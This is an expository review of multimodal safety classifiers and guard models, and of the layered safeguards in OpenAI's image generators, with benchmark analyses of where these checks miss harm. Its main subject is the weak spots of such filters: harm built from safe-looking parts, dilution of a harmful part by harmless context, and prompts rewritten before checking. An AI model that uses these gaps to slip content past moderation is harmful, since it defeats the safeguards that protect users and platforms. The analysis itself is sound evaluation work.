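*SingGuard* (2026) presents another multimodal guard model and includes a test in which the same content can change from safe to unsafe when the active rule changes. An operator who considers it harmful to remove a woman's hijab from a photograph could add a rule against it. But the model may not apply an unfamiliar rule reliably. Google's team trained ShieldGemma 2 specifically on three policies and warns that it did not train the model on others.

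Some guard models need a separate pass through the network for each policy, which takes more compute. Mistral recommends asking Shieldstral one question per policy, or a single broad question with the categories listed in the instructions. Google's team suggests storing the computations for the image and shared instructions so that the model doesn't repeat them for each policy.

Separate judgments also cause problems in video and audio. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who present a reasoning guard for text, images, video and audio in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, point out that many guard models judge a video frame by frame and combine the results. Such a model can miss harm that comes from the order of the actions when no single frame is harmful. Similarly, a system that transcribes speech and checks only the words misses a hostile tone of voice.

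### Six systems from their makers' documents

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation service, and Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) each describe a guard model that anyone can download.

| System | Content it judges | Policy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation (2024) | Text, images or both | 13 fixed categories, 6 of which cover images | An overall flag, plus a flag and a score per category |
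| Llama Guard 3 Vision (2024) | Text with one image, with or without a response | 13 categories | "Safe", or "unsafe" with categories |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | Text, with or without several images, or a response | 14 categories, one of them for text only | "Safe", or "unsafe" with categories |
| ShieldGemma 2 (2025) | One image | 3 default policies, or the operator's own | Probability that the image breaks the policy |
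| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (June 2026) | A prompt, with or without one image and a response | NVIDIA's standard categories, or the operator's own policy | Labels for prompt and response, with categories on request |
| Shieldstral (August 2026) | Text, an image or both | Any policy phrased as a yes-or-no question | Score from 0 to 1 |

All of these are guard models except omni-moderation, which resembles the shared-representation design in that it gives each category a separate score. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says omni-moderation is based on GPT-4o and can judge an image alone or with text, but gives few details of how the model produces its scores.

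### Harms outside the categories

Omni-moderation evaluates images in only six categories: violence, graphic violence, sexual content, self-harm, intent to self-harm, and instructions for self-harm. The other seven categories apply only to text: hate, threatening hate, harassment, threatening harassment, advice on illicit acts, advice on violent illicit acts, and sexual content involving minors. OpenAI offers approved organizations a separate classifier for suspected images of child sexual abuse.

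According to OpenAI's guide for developers, an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in all seven text-only categories. The 0 means the service did not check the image for those harms, but an operator could easily mistake it for a finding that the image is safe. If someone uploads a picture of a colleague drawn as a clown with the caption "our new manager", the service could detect harassment only from the caption, which is harmless on its own.

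Cui and colleagues built a test of combined harm with 2,100 pairs of text and image, divided equally among seven kinds of risk. Omni-moderation has no counterpart for two of these, misinformation and violations of morality, and its counterparts for discrimination and illegal activities cover only text. If the service fails to flag a pair from one of these four groups, the miss may reflect what OpenAI designed it to cover more than the underlying model's ability to connect a text with an image.

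In its June 2026 document, OpenAI reports accuracy only for text, from tests run in September 2024, so the results don't show how well the classifier judges text and images together. OpenAI measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The results range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. OpenAI also warns of bias linked to demographic groups, which it reduced by adding artificial examples to the training data. In the guide, it advises developers to treat the classifier's scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block.

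ShieldGemma 2 has the opposite gap, because it judges only the image. It is multimodal because it processes a written policy along with the image, but it doesn't judge the user's request. Google also places two kinds of combined harm outside its scope: images made harmful by text written on them, and conversations that mix text and images. An operator who runs ShieldGemma 2 beside a text classifier gets separate scores for text and images, with the weakness described above.

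The default policies of ShieldGemma 2 cover sexually explicit images, gore and dangerous content such as how to build a weapon. On Google's own test images, its F1 was 0.89 for sexual content, 0.94 for dangerous content and 0.85 for violence. Mistral reports an F1 of 0.55 for it on UnsafeBench, a public set of images. UnsafeBench covers 11 kinds of content, including spam and political images, so some of the misses may fall outside the three policies, but that can't fully explain the low score. When Google's team kept only the UnsafeBench images closest to its policies and relabelled them to match, the F1 for sexual content was still just 0.64.

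Omni-moderation and Llama Guard 3 Vision are broadly designed for explicit harm, as Cui and colleagues say, but Meta's privacy rule is an exception because it covers harm that comes from combining an innocent photograph with an innocent question. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a real person and ask what makes her famous. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to label a response unsafe if it tries to identify her, even if it gets the name wrong.

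### Why prompts are harder to judge than responses

Llama Guard 3 Vision was much better at judging responses than prompts in Meta's 2024 test:

| Task | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the prompt | 62.3% | 89.1% | 5.2% |
| Judging the response | 91.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |

Chi and colleagues blame the ambiguity of prompts with images. If a user uploads a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the answer may depend on which object the user means. The response usually makes this clear by naming the object, so they recommend judging the response in such cases. A service that checks only prompts can't do this.

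Chi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same categories. It caught 84.3% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 48.5% of the harmless ones. These rates are somewhat inflated because GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify a prompt, and the researchers counted each refusal as "unsafe".

Meta's later tests make the high figures for responses look less reliable. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of harmful responses to prompts with one image and 61% of those to prompts with several, with a false-alarm rate of 9% in both cases. It says the one-image recall is 10% better than Llama Guard 3 Vision's. If that means percentage points, the older model caught about 31% in this test, compared with 91.6% in the 2024 test. The later figures weight each category equally, and the two sets of test examples must also differ a great deal, so neither figure is a reliable guide to what an operator should expect.

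The comparison on prompts with several images is also uneven. Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image, so Meta gave it just the last one in each prompt. If the harm depended on an earlier image, the older model did not receive that image.

### What the training examples teach

Whether a model that processes text and image together learns to look for harm in the combination depends on its training examples.

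OpenAI describes the data for omni-moderation only in general terms, as public material, data from partners, and content from users and human trainers, with expert labels and some artificial examples. Chi and colleagues give more detail about Llama Guard 3 Vision, which they trained on 22,500 prompts with images and 40,034 examples that also included a response. People labelled some of these, and a large language model labelled the rest. They also added text-only examples from an earlier guard model, each with a dummy image. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on data from earlier models, plus data in more languages and prompts that mostly had two to five images. About three-quarters of the final mixture was text only.

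For ShieldGemma 2, Google's team generated about 10,000 images per policy and added 120,000 real ones from the web. To find real images that might break a policy, the team ran a text classifier on their captions and kept those with a violation probability above 0.1 in at least one category. This is an efficient way to search billions of images, but a disturbing image with a bland caption was less likely to get into the training set. The team also generated images from prompts that an older classifier had misjudged. According to the reported scores, leaving these images out lowered F1 by 2.4 points for dangerous content and 2.7 for violence.

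For Nemotron 3.5, NVIDIA paired fewer than a million images, some from Wikimedia, with prompts written by people or generated by models. People labelled much of the data, but NVIDIA let labellers skip very graphic images for their own protection. Safe inputs rarely led to unsafe responses in the human-labelled data, so NVIDIA generated more examples of this. The model can write out its reasoning when it applies an operator's own policy.

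Nemotron 3.5 labelled 89% of prompts correctly on VLGuard, a public test with images. On MM-SafetyBench, another public test with images, its accuracy was 55% and its F1 was 0.71. These scores are consistent with every prompt in MM-SafetyBench being harmful, because precision would then be 100% and an F1 of 0.71 would correspond to a recall of 55%. The model therefore probably missed 45% of the harmful prompts in that set. The VLGuard result is hard to interpret because a model can do well there without relating the image to the request. Zhang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.989 on VLGuard with a simple classifier that used only the colours in different parts of each image.

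Among classifiers whose makers report the size of their training sets, Shieldstral has by far the largest, with about 54.1 million examples, but only 4.5 million of them include images. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that unsafe images are scarce because a language model can't produce them the way it produces text. The developers therefore used ordinary pictures as safe examples and varied the questions about each image. They reversed about 30% of the question phrasings, as in "Is this image safe from violence?", so that the model couldn't treat every "yes" as a sign of danger.

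For data that pairs images with text, the developers ask three kinds of question: whether the image alone is unsafe, whether the text alone is unsafe, and whether the two together are unsafe. *Shieldstral* labels the combination unsafe "if either component is unsafe". Taken literally, this rule is the same as taking the larger of two separate scores. The note about the peanuts would be labelled safe, and the model would learn to pass it, even though its attention layers could compare the allergy with the food.

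## How often is harm missed when each part looks safe?

Moderation services and guard models miss most harm that arises only when safe-looking parts are combined. In two tests from 2025 and 2026, they caught between 0% and 30% of the harmful cases. Large general-purpose models usually caught more than half, but the one that caught the most, 94%, also flagged a third of the harmless cases. Small models that researchers had trained on the same kind of harm did best.

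### Hateful memes

Much of the early work on combined harm used memes, which are pictures with a short caption. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a harmless caption, "love the way you smell today", that becomes an insult when paired with a harmless photograph of a skunk.

The Facebook researchers rebuilt 10,000 memes from social media with licensed photographs. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a small change to the picture or caption that would make it harmless. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the insult into a compliment, and changing the caption to one about the particular smell of skunks turns it into a plain statement. The same picture or caption can therefore appear in both hateful and harmless memes. The researchers also removed memes with slurs, which are hateful whatever the picture shows.

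Half of the memes in the test set are hateful. In most of these (40% of the set), the hate depends on both the picture and the caption. The harmless half includes memes with swapped pictures (20% of the set) and memes with swapped captions (another 20%).

| Judge (2020) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People | 84.7% |
| Best model that processed text and image together | 69.5% |
| Average of separate text and image scores | 63.2% |
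| Text only | 62.8% |
| Image only | 52.7% |

Averaging the separate scores barely improved on the text score alone. In theory, adding the scores could distinguish the insult from its harmless variants, just as it can distinguish a request to serve spoiled food. This would require the image classifier to give skunks a high score, even though a skunk doesn't suggest hate without the caption.

Captions are still useful despite the swaps. Memes with swapped pictures make up only 20% of the test set, so a classifier that gave every caption the label that was correct with its original picture could score 80% without processing any images. The human score is also an imperfect benchmark, because annotators often disagreed about what counts as hate (Cohen's kappa was 0.68).

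Facebook also held a public competition with these memes. The entry that came third among 3,173 participants was still clearly less accurate than people, according to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020).

By September 2026, a small model trained for the task had nearly closed the gap. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and raised its accuracy from 63.4% to 83.5%. Before training, it was barely more accurate than the text-only classifier of 2020. Using a larger model helped less than training did. A system built on the 72-billion-parameter version, with no training on memes, scored 75.8%.

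Xu and colleagues left out closed models such as OpenAI's because the providers' own filters might block answers about very harmful memes. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) reports a test of such models on 354 memes from a different dataset, HarMeme. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 78.8% accuracy, while Kimi K2.6 separated harmful from harmless memes only slightly better than chance.

Simple embedding checks do much worse on Hateful Memes. *GatedCLIP* (2026) reports that averaging CLIP's text and image embeddings gave an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. A learned way to combine the two embeddings reached 0.66. A linear classifier on averaged embeddings has the same weakness as adding separate text and image scores.

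### Pairs of text and image

Cui and colleagues built the MMIT dataset to train and test their guard model, ShieldVLM. Half of the dataset's 2,100 pairs are statements that someone might post, as with a meme, and half are prompts that ask a model to do something. They cover seven kinds of risk: offensive content, discrimination, physical harm, illegal activities, immoral conduct, damage to privacy or property, and misinformation.

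About 30% of the pairs come from earlier datasets. The largest share, 430 prompts, comes from *VLSBench* (2024), which found that models could pass older multimodal safety tests by learning from the text alone. GPT-4o and an image generator produced most of the remaining pairs, and people reviewed them all.

The dataset's definition of harm is broad. In one pair, text about women's contributions to society accompanies a picture of housework, which the researchers count as a gender stereotype. In another, a question and a picture together suggest that penguins can fly. A moderation service might reasonably allow the penguin pair even if it detected the combined meaning.

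Cui and colleagues compared how well classifiers detect this implied harm and explicit harm from other datasets, using F1 scores for the unsafe class on a scale from 0 to 100. OpenAI's omni-moderation scored 0.7 on implied statements and 86.4 on explicit ones. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 8.2 on prompts with implied harm and 63.8 on prompts with explicit harm.

F1 doesn't directly show how many harmful cases a classifier missed, but the published accuracy makes it possible to work this out. If "errors" means misses and false alarms together, then, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 1,

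F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + errors)

and therefore

caught = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1))

Llama Guard 3 Vision caught 9 of the 210 harmful prompts among the 420 test prompts and raised no false alarms. These counts follow from its accuracy of 52.14% and F1 of 0.0822. The accuracy implies 201 errors, and the F1 then implies 0.0822 × 201 / (2 × 0.9178) ≈ 9 harmful prompts caught. The 201 harmful prompts it missed account for all its errors.

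The same calculation gives these shares for prompts:

| Classifier | Implied harm caught | Explicit harm caught |
|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | 0% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 4% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model | 32% | 61% |
| ShieldVLM | 84% | 91% |

None of the four flagged more than about 2% of the harmless prompts.

The zero for omni-moderation is exact, because it labelled every implied prompt safe. No other result would give both its accuracy of 50.00% and its F1 of 66.67 for the safe class. On implied statements, the same two measures imply that it caught at most one harmful statement.

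Combined harm explains only part of the result, because omni-moderation was also weak on explicit prompts, with an F1 of 14.8. Those prompts came from a collection of attempts to get past safeguards, which may be harder to recognize than ordinary harmful requests. The service also lacks image categories for several of the risks in MMIT.

Omni-moderation scored 86.4 on explicit statements, only 5.5 points more than a classifier that flagged everything would have scored, because about two-thirds of the statements were harmful. The published figures imply that it caught 88% of the harmful statements and flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Still, it flagged explicit statements readily and implied cases almost never, so it must be responding to something that the implied cases lack.

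GPT-4o did much better than the two moderation products. It correctly labelled 87.5% of the prompts with implied or no harm, compared with 92.8% in the explicit test. On statements the gap was wider, 74.9% compared with 92.0%, and GPT-4o caught only about 53% of the implied harm.

Conversations (a prompt with an image, plus a model's response) were the hardest to classify. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 56.7% and ShieldVLM's to 74.8%. Meta found the opposite for Llama Guard 3 Vision, which judged responses better than prompts. In MMIT, a response can add harmless-sounding text instead of making the request clearer, and the classifier has to relate that text to both the question and the image.

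### Which combinations are hardest?

Cui and colleagues sort the pairs by the way in which text and image combine:

| Kind of combination | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | One part changes the meaning of the other | "Odd clothing" next to ethnic dress |
| Contextualization | An ordinary act is wrong in the setting shown | A joke among mourners |
| Metaphor | A symbol or slang term stands for something else | A clown that expresses contempt |
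| Implication | The parts together suggest a motive or consequence | Following someone, next to a shadowy figure |
| Knowledge | The harm depends on a custom or fact | Chrysanthemums at a wedding |

Most models did best on contextualization, where the text names the act and the picture shows the setting. Metaphor and knowledge were hardest for most models. A classifier may have learned that some cultures associate chrysanthemums with mourning, but it also has to detect when that association is relevant to a picture.

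This may help explain differences between the kinds of risk. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the other models, did well on illegal activities, physical harm, and privacy and property, where more than 30% of the pairs rely on contextualization. ShieldVLM's advantage was clearest on discrimination, which more often depends on metaphor and knowledge.

### The test without reasoning

ShieldVLM writes an analysis before its label. It first considers the text and image separately, then what they imply together. To find out how much this helps, Cui and colleagues trained a version that gives only the label, and told GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the same. The figures are average accuracies across statements, prompts and conversations:

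| Model | Implied harm, with analysis | Implied harm, label only | Explicit harm, with analysis | Explicit harm, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldVLM | 85.0% | 84.2% | 89.2% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1% | 70.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.5% | 73.9% | 86.5% | 84.2% |

Without the analysis, the two general-purpose models lost about 3 to 4 percentage points on implied harm. ShieldVLM lost less than one point on implied harm but 5.5 points on explicit harm, although its creators designed the analysis mainly for implied harm.

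They suspect that the label-only version learned superficial patterns. Such patterns would help on the implied test, which resembles the training data, but not on the explicit test, which uses other datasets. The harmless pairs in MMIT's training and test sets also come from different sources than most of the harmful ones, so a model could easily learn such patterns. If so, ShieldVLM's 85.0% also overstates how well it interprets the pairs.

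Training a classifier to explain a meme before labelling it can make it less accurate. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way, it scored 72.0% on Hateful Memes, compared with 75.6% when they trained it on labels alone. They argue that learning to explain interferes with learning to classify. In their best method, they trained the model first on explanations that drew on Wikipedia, then on giving labels, and finally on memes it had been unsure about. It scored 81.9% after the first two stages and 83.5% after the third. The explanations therefore helped as preparation, even though the final model could label a meme without writing one.

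### Sets of images

Harm can also come from a combination of pictures without any text. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe, as an example, three images that show scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each could be harmless on its own, but together they suggest an overdose.

Their dataset, MIIT, contains 1,434 harmful sets in seven categories and as many harmless ones. They used it to train MiShield, a guard model that writes three sentences before its label. The first describes the important objects, the second how they relate across the images, and the third what follows. The test set has 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets.

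The commercial moderation services accept only one image at a time, so the researchers merged each set into a single picture for them. They also ran the other models on merged pictures, which makes the comparison fairer:

| Classifier | Caught, separate images | False alarms, separate images | Caught, merged image | False alarms, merged image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| omni-moderation | – | – | 16.4% | 3.5% |
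| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 0.7% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.8% | 64.1% | 9.1% |
| MiShield | 92.0% | 9.8% | 70.0% | 3.1% |

Three other commercial services, from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, caught 10.5%, 22.0% and 30.0% of the harmful sets in merged form.

Merging alone cut GPT-5.4's recall by 17 percentage points and raised its false-alarm rate, so the model became worse at telling harmful sets from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell by 30 points, but its false-alarm rate also fell by 24, so it mostly became less likely to flag any set, harmful or harmless. Omni-moderation's 16.4% is partly due to the merged format, but the general-purpose models still caught about four times as many sets in that format.

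Almost half of the harmful sets in MIIT show regulated goods, hate and extremism, or financial crime, and omni-moderation has no image categories for these. If it caught none of them, and the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, it would have caught about 32% of the remaining harmful sets. That is better than its overall rate of 16.4%, but it would still have missed about two in three sets in categories such as violence and self-harm, which OpenAI says the service covers.

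Claude Opus 4.6 caught the largest share of harmful sets, but as a filter on a platform where one set in 1,000 was harmful, it would wrongly flag about 350 harmless sets for every harmful one it caught. The figure would be about 106 for MiShield and 83 for GPT-5.4. The three general-purpose models in the table date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. However, these three also helped to assign the labels, which probably inflates their scores. The researchers accepted a label automatically when all three agreed, and had people check the rest.

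MiShield sometimes infers a threat from a combination of harmless objects. For example, it interpreted a wooden crate with straw and a green, textured object as someone packing a landmine. It also sometimes misses the harm in a combination, as when it mistook pills and a digital scale for sweets and their packaging. GPT-5.4 raised a false alarm too, interpreting pictures of collectibles, cash and handwritten records as an illegal deal rather than a hobbyist's sale.

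Concrete objects seem to make the task easier. MiShield did better on regulated goods and violence than on sexual and gory content, where a suggestive picture may be fashion photography and a red liquid may be paint or food.

### Requests with audio and video

Some generators now accept text, images, audio and video together. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 11,024 harmful requests to such generators, covering every combination of two or more of these formats. Each part is safe alone in 1,450 of the requests, only some parts are harmful in 7,224, and every part is harmful in the remaining 2,350.

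The overall results therefore mostly concern harm that is explicit in at least one part. Qwen3Guard, which processes only text, caught 66.3% of the harmful requests that combined text and an image. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that processed both parts, caught 58.5%.

Jiang and colleagues also built their own classifier, PerceptGuard, by training a small model to relate the risk of a whole request to the risks of its parts. Let r be the score for the whole request and m the highest score of any part alone. When safe parts combine into something harmful, the training penalty is

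penalty = max(0, m + 0.2 − r)

This pushes the joint score at least 0.2 above the score of every part. Taking the larger of two separate scores could never satisfy this condition. When the parts and the whole are all safe, the penalty is instead

penalty = max(0, r − m − 0.05)

which discourages the model from treating every combination as suspicious. A similar penalty applies when exactly one part is harmful, and keeps the joint score from falling more than 0.05 below the score of that part.

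Suppose two parts of a request are safe separately, scoring 0.05 and 0.10, but harmful together. If the joint score is 0.15, the penalty is 0.15. If the joint score rises to 0.30, the penalty falls to zero, but the classifier still allows the request because its threshold is 0.5. The researchers therefore also train PerceptGuard on ordinary safe and unsafe labels.

The clearest evidence on combined harm comes from 725 requests in which the harm emerges only from the order of the parts. The table compares them with 6,475 requests that state the harm:

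| Classifier | Stated harm caught | Combined harm caught |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptGuard | 85.4% | 91.7% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 85.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 73.8% | 48.8% |

The penalties account for only a small part of PerceptGuard's lead on combined harm. A version trained only on ordinary labels caught 82.5% of these requests. The penalties raised this to 87.3%, written explanations in the training data to 90.3%, and labels for the kind of intent to 91.7%.

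Training examples probably explain much of the rest. The researchers kept the test scenarios out of PerceptGuard's training data, but they added 836 harmful requests made with some of the same methods as the test requests. Of these, 282 spread the harm over an ordered sequence.

### When harmless parts hide a harmful one

Harmless context can also distract a multimodal classifier from a part that is openly harmful, much as it dilutes a text embedding. Jiang and colleagues took 100 requests with one harmful part and added harmless parts in other formats, leaving the harmful part unchanged:

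| Classifier | Caught with 1 harmless part | With 2 | With 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 79% | 70% | 60% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 73% | 59% | 56% |
| PerceptGuard | 76% | 89% | 79% |

Checking every part separately as well as together would address this problem, because the classifier would also judge the harmful part without the others around it. It wouldn't help when the harm comes only from combining the parts, and it would take more compute.

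More context can lower accuracy even when it is relevant. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) presents 2,455 memes and other posts from X, 4chan and Weibo. When models also received the text surrounding a meme, they became less accurate at detecting hate, although a person would normally use that text to work out what the poster meant.

Classifiers can also make the opposite error and flag a safe combination because its parts look alarming, such as a violent phrase next to a picture that shows the phrase comes from a work of fiction. Jiang and colleagues tested six classifiers on 428 such pairs from another dataset. PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 42.5% of them, Shieldstral 56.1%, and the other four between 65.0% and 78.3%. On 550 easier combinations, made by removing the harmful parts from other requests, PerceptGuard flagged 8.5%, Qwen3-Omni 10.2% and GuardReasoner-Omni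 24.0%.

SingGuard caught 96.3% of the harmful requests with text and an image, more than PerceptGuard's 85.2%, but it also flagged 68.2% of the 428 harmless pairs. A classifier that flags any request with an alarming part can achieve high recall on harmful requests without relating the parts to each other.

### What the tests have in common

In all four tests, training on similar examples produced the best overall results, including a gain of 20 percentage points on Hateful Memes. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to create ShieldVLM raised accuracy on MMIT prompts from 65.7% to 91.2%. Training Qwen3-VL-8B to create MiShield raised accuracy on MIIT from 70.6% to 91.1%. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters can evidently learn to recognize many combinations, so the poor results of commercial services don't show that the task needs a very large model.

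It is less clear how well this ability carries over to new kinds of harm. Lv and colleagues held back some risk categories during training and tested MiShield on them. Its accuracy was 86.7%, still slightly above GPT-5.4's 84.7%. But the held-back sets came from the same process as the training sets, and sets that real users put together may differ more.

The tests use different standards for what a classifier should catch. Hateful Memes uses a single written definition of hate, while MMIT includes bad manners and false beliefs about penguins. A low score on Hateful Memes is therefore stronger evidence that a classifier failed to connect text and image, since a low score on MMIT may partly reflect a classifier policy narrower than the test's.

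The benchmarks also differ in how well they measure false alarms. Hateful Memes has the most demanding harmless examples, because many share a picture or caption with a hateful meme. MIIT's harmless sets include some that look suspicious. The main set in Multi2AV-Safety has no harmless requests, so its recall figures mean little without the separate tests of false alarms.

Only Hateful Memes includes a human score, so it is hard to know how much classifiers could still improve on the other benchmarks. When four annotators reviewed 200 of MiShield's decisions, they agreed with 88.0% of its labels and found 84.5% of its explanations reasonable. The 88.0% agreement is slightly lower than MiShield's accuracy on the test set, so people would probably dispute some of the labels counted as correct.

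## How much can be judged from the prompt alone?

A prompt check can stop a request before the service uses computing power on it, but it has to predict what the model will produce. In tests of ChatGPT's image generator, the prompt check would have caught 77% of the requests that led to a forbidden picture in the ordinary mode and 48% in the "thinking" mode.

### What each layer caught in ChatGPT Images 2.0

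For its April 2026 system card, OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. A grading model judged each image ten times and found by consensus that 685 broke the policy. OpenAI then worked out which of these the prompt layer alone and the image layer alone would have caught.

OpenAI also ran the prompts in thinking mode, where the model reasons and uses tools such as web search before generating a picture. So few of these pictures broke the policy that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get a larger sample. It ended up with 6,944 pictures, 464 of which broke the policy.

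The prompt layer caught 77.2% of the violating pictures in the ordinary mode and 47.8% in thinking mode. The image layer caught 87.3% and 76.9%, and the two layers together caught 96.1% and 87.5%. The published counts also make it possible to work out how much the layers overlapped:

| Violating pictures | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |
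| Caught only by the image layer | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by neither | 27 | 58 |
| Total | 685 | 464 |

The prompt layer helps even though the image layer catches more. In the ordinary mode, the prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 pictures that the image layer missed (69%). In thinking mode, it caught 49 of the 107 missed (46%). These rates are only a little below the prompt layer's overall rates, so the two layers mostly fail on different cases.

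All of these percentages cover only requests that produced a violating picture, so 77.2% is the share of those requests that the prompt layer flagged. Recall over all harmful requests would also have to count the other 2,427 prompts, which OpenAI had designed to cause violations too. The card doesn't give the number of these that the layer flagged. If all 3,112 prompts count as harmful, the layer's recall could be anywhere from 17% (if it flagged none of the 2,427) to 95% (if it flagged them all).

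Whether flagging one of those 2,427 prompts would be a mistake depends on whether the labels are based on the prompt's wording or on the outcome. The test included no ordinary requests, so it doesn't measure how often the prompt layer blocks innocent users.

Although combined recall was lower in thinking mode, the share of all pictures that broke the policy and escaped both layers, and so would have reached users, was about the same in both modes. It was 0.9% in the ordinary mode (27 of 3,112) and 0.8% in thinking mode (58 of 6,944), because thinking mode made far fewer violating pictures.

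### Why might thinking mode be harder for the prompt layer?

OpenAI attributes the smaller number of violations to training that teaches the thinking model to turn a bad request into a safe one. OpenAI doesn't explain why the prompt layer catches a smaller share of the remaining violations, so the possible reasons below are conjecture.

The most likely explanation seems to be selection. If the thinking model is good at recognizing openly harmful requests, it will prevent violations from many of the same requests that the prompt layer catches. The remaining violations then come mainly from subtler requests. Suppose that 300 violating pictures come from obvious requests and 100 from subtle ones, and that the prompt layer catches 90% of the obvious requests and 40% of the subtle ones. It then catches 77.5% overall. If thinking mode cuts the number of violating pictures from obvious requests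 to 20 and from subtle ones to 80, the overall rate falls to 50%, although the prompt layer hasn't changed.

The published counts fit this explanation. Per 1,000 pictures, violations the prompt layer would have caught fell from 170 in the ordinary mode to 32 in thinking mode, a drop of 81%. Violations it would have missed fell only from 50 to 35, or 30%. The image layer's rate also dropped, which suggests that the remaining cases were harder to judge in general.

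Thinking mode might also add harmful content after the prompt check. It can search the web and develop a short prompt into a detailed picture, so the finished image may contain much that the user never mentioned. Another possibility is that the prompt layer examines a version of the request that the model has rewritten in blander words. OpenAI writes that its monitor checks all text and images "provided to the image generation tool". This text may differ from what the user typed.

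The repeated runs could also affect the prompt layer's rate. A prompt that gets past the thinking model once may do so again, so a few prompts could account for many of the 464 pictures. If the prompt layer missed several of those prompts, each repeat would lower its rate further.

Other image generators handle bad requests differently. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes an outside test of Nano Banana Pro, which modifies prompts to make the picture safer, and Seedream 4.5, which tends to either block a request or let it through unchanged. On a public benchmark, Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52% and Seedream had 40%. Both did badly on violent and disturbing content, and when a request got past Seedream's filters, the picture was often highly toxic. If the selection explanation is right, a prompt check would show higher recall on a system like Seedream than on one that rewrites prompts,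 because more openly harmful requests would end in a violation.

### From GPT-4o to Images 2.6

Checking the prompt became harder when image generation moved into the chatbot. In March 2025, OpenAI introduced image generation in GPT-4o, which is built into ChatGPT and, unlike the earlier DALL·E, isn't a diffusion model. OpenAI (2025) warned that this brought new capabilities and risks, including the risks of turning one image into another. When a user uploads a picture and writes "make her look older", you can tell almost nothing from the text alone about who could be hurt.

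The safeguards already included text and image classifiers at that time. According to the Images 2.0 card, a multimodal monitor trained to reason about content policies examined both the inputs and the output image. For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes a monitor also trained to reason about prompt intent. It also lists a combined analysis of input images and prompts to detect malicious edits. Judging the two together is necessary when the harm comes from their combination.

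The published results don't show whether these changes helped. OpenAI tested two versions of the new generator, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on the same adversarial prompts:

| Generator | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only those where their outcomes differ. If outcomes differed on ten prompts and eight favoured the new system, the p-value would be 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With so few unsafe pictures, even a real improvement could fail to be statistically significant.

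The new generators produced significantly more safe pictures, and the safeguards blocked significantly fewer requests. Since OpenAI changed the generator and the safeguards together, the test can't separate the effect of the intent training from that of the new generator. The Images 2.5 card also has no separate rates for the prompt and image layers, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 77.2%.

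The 1.64% for Images 2.0 also differs from the 0.9% in its own card. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which could come from different prompts, a different grader or later changes to the system. So only the comparison within each card is reliable.

Results by category are more informative about implied harm. The table shows the results for Sunburst in three categories, with a last column calculated from the published rates:

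| Category | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of blocked and unsafe cases that were shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Political content | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |

If every blocked request would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, the safeguards missed about one in five cases of wrongdoing but fewer than one in 100 cases of sexual content. A likely reason is that nudity is visible in the picture, while a picture that helps with wrongdoing, such as a fake receipt, may look ordinary. But the numbers are small, as the published percentages for wrongdoing fit a group of 245 prompts, in which 2.86% would be seven pictures. The same calculation gives a miss rate of 20% for Images 2.0, so there is no sign of progress in this category.

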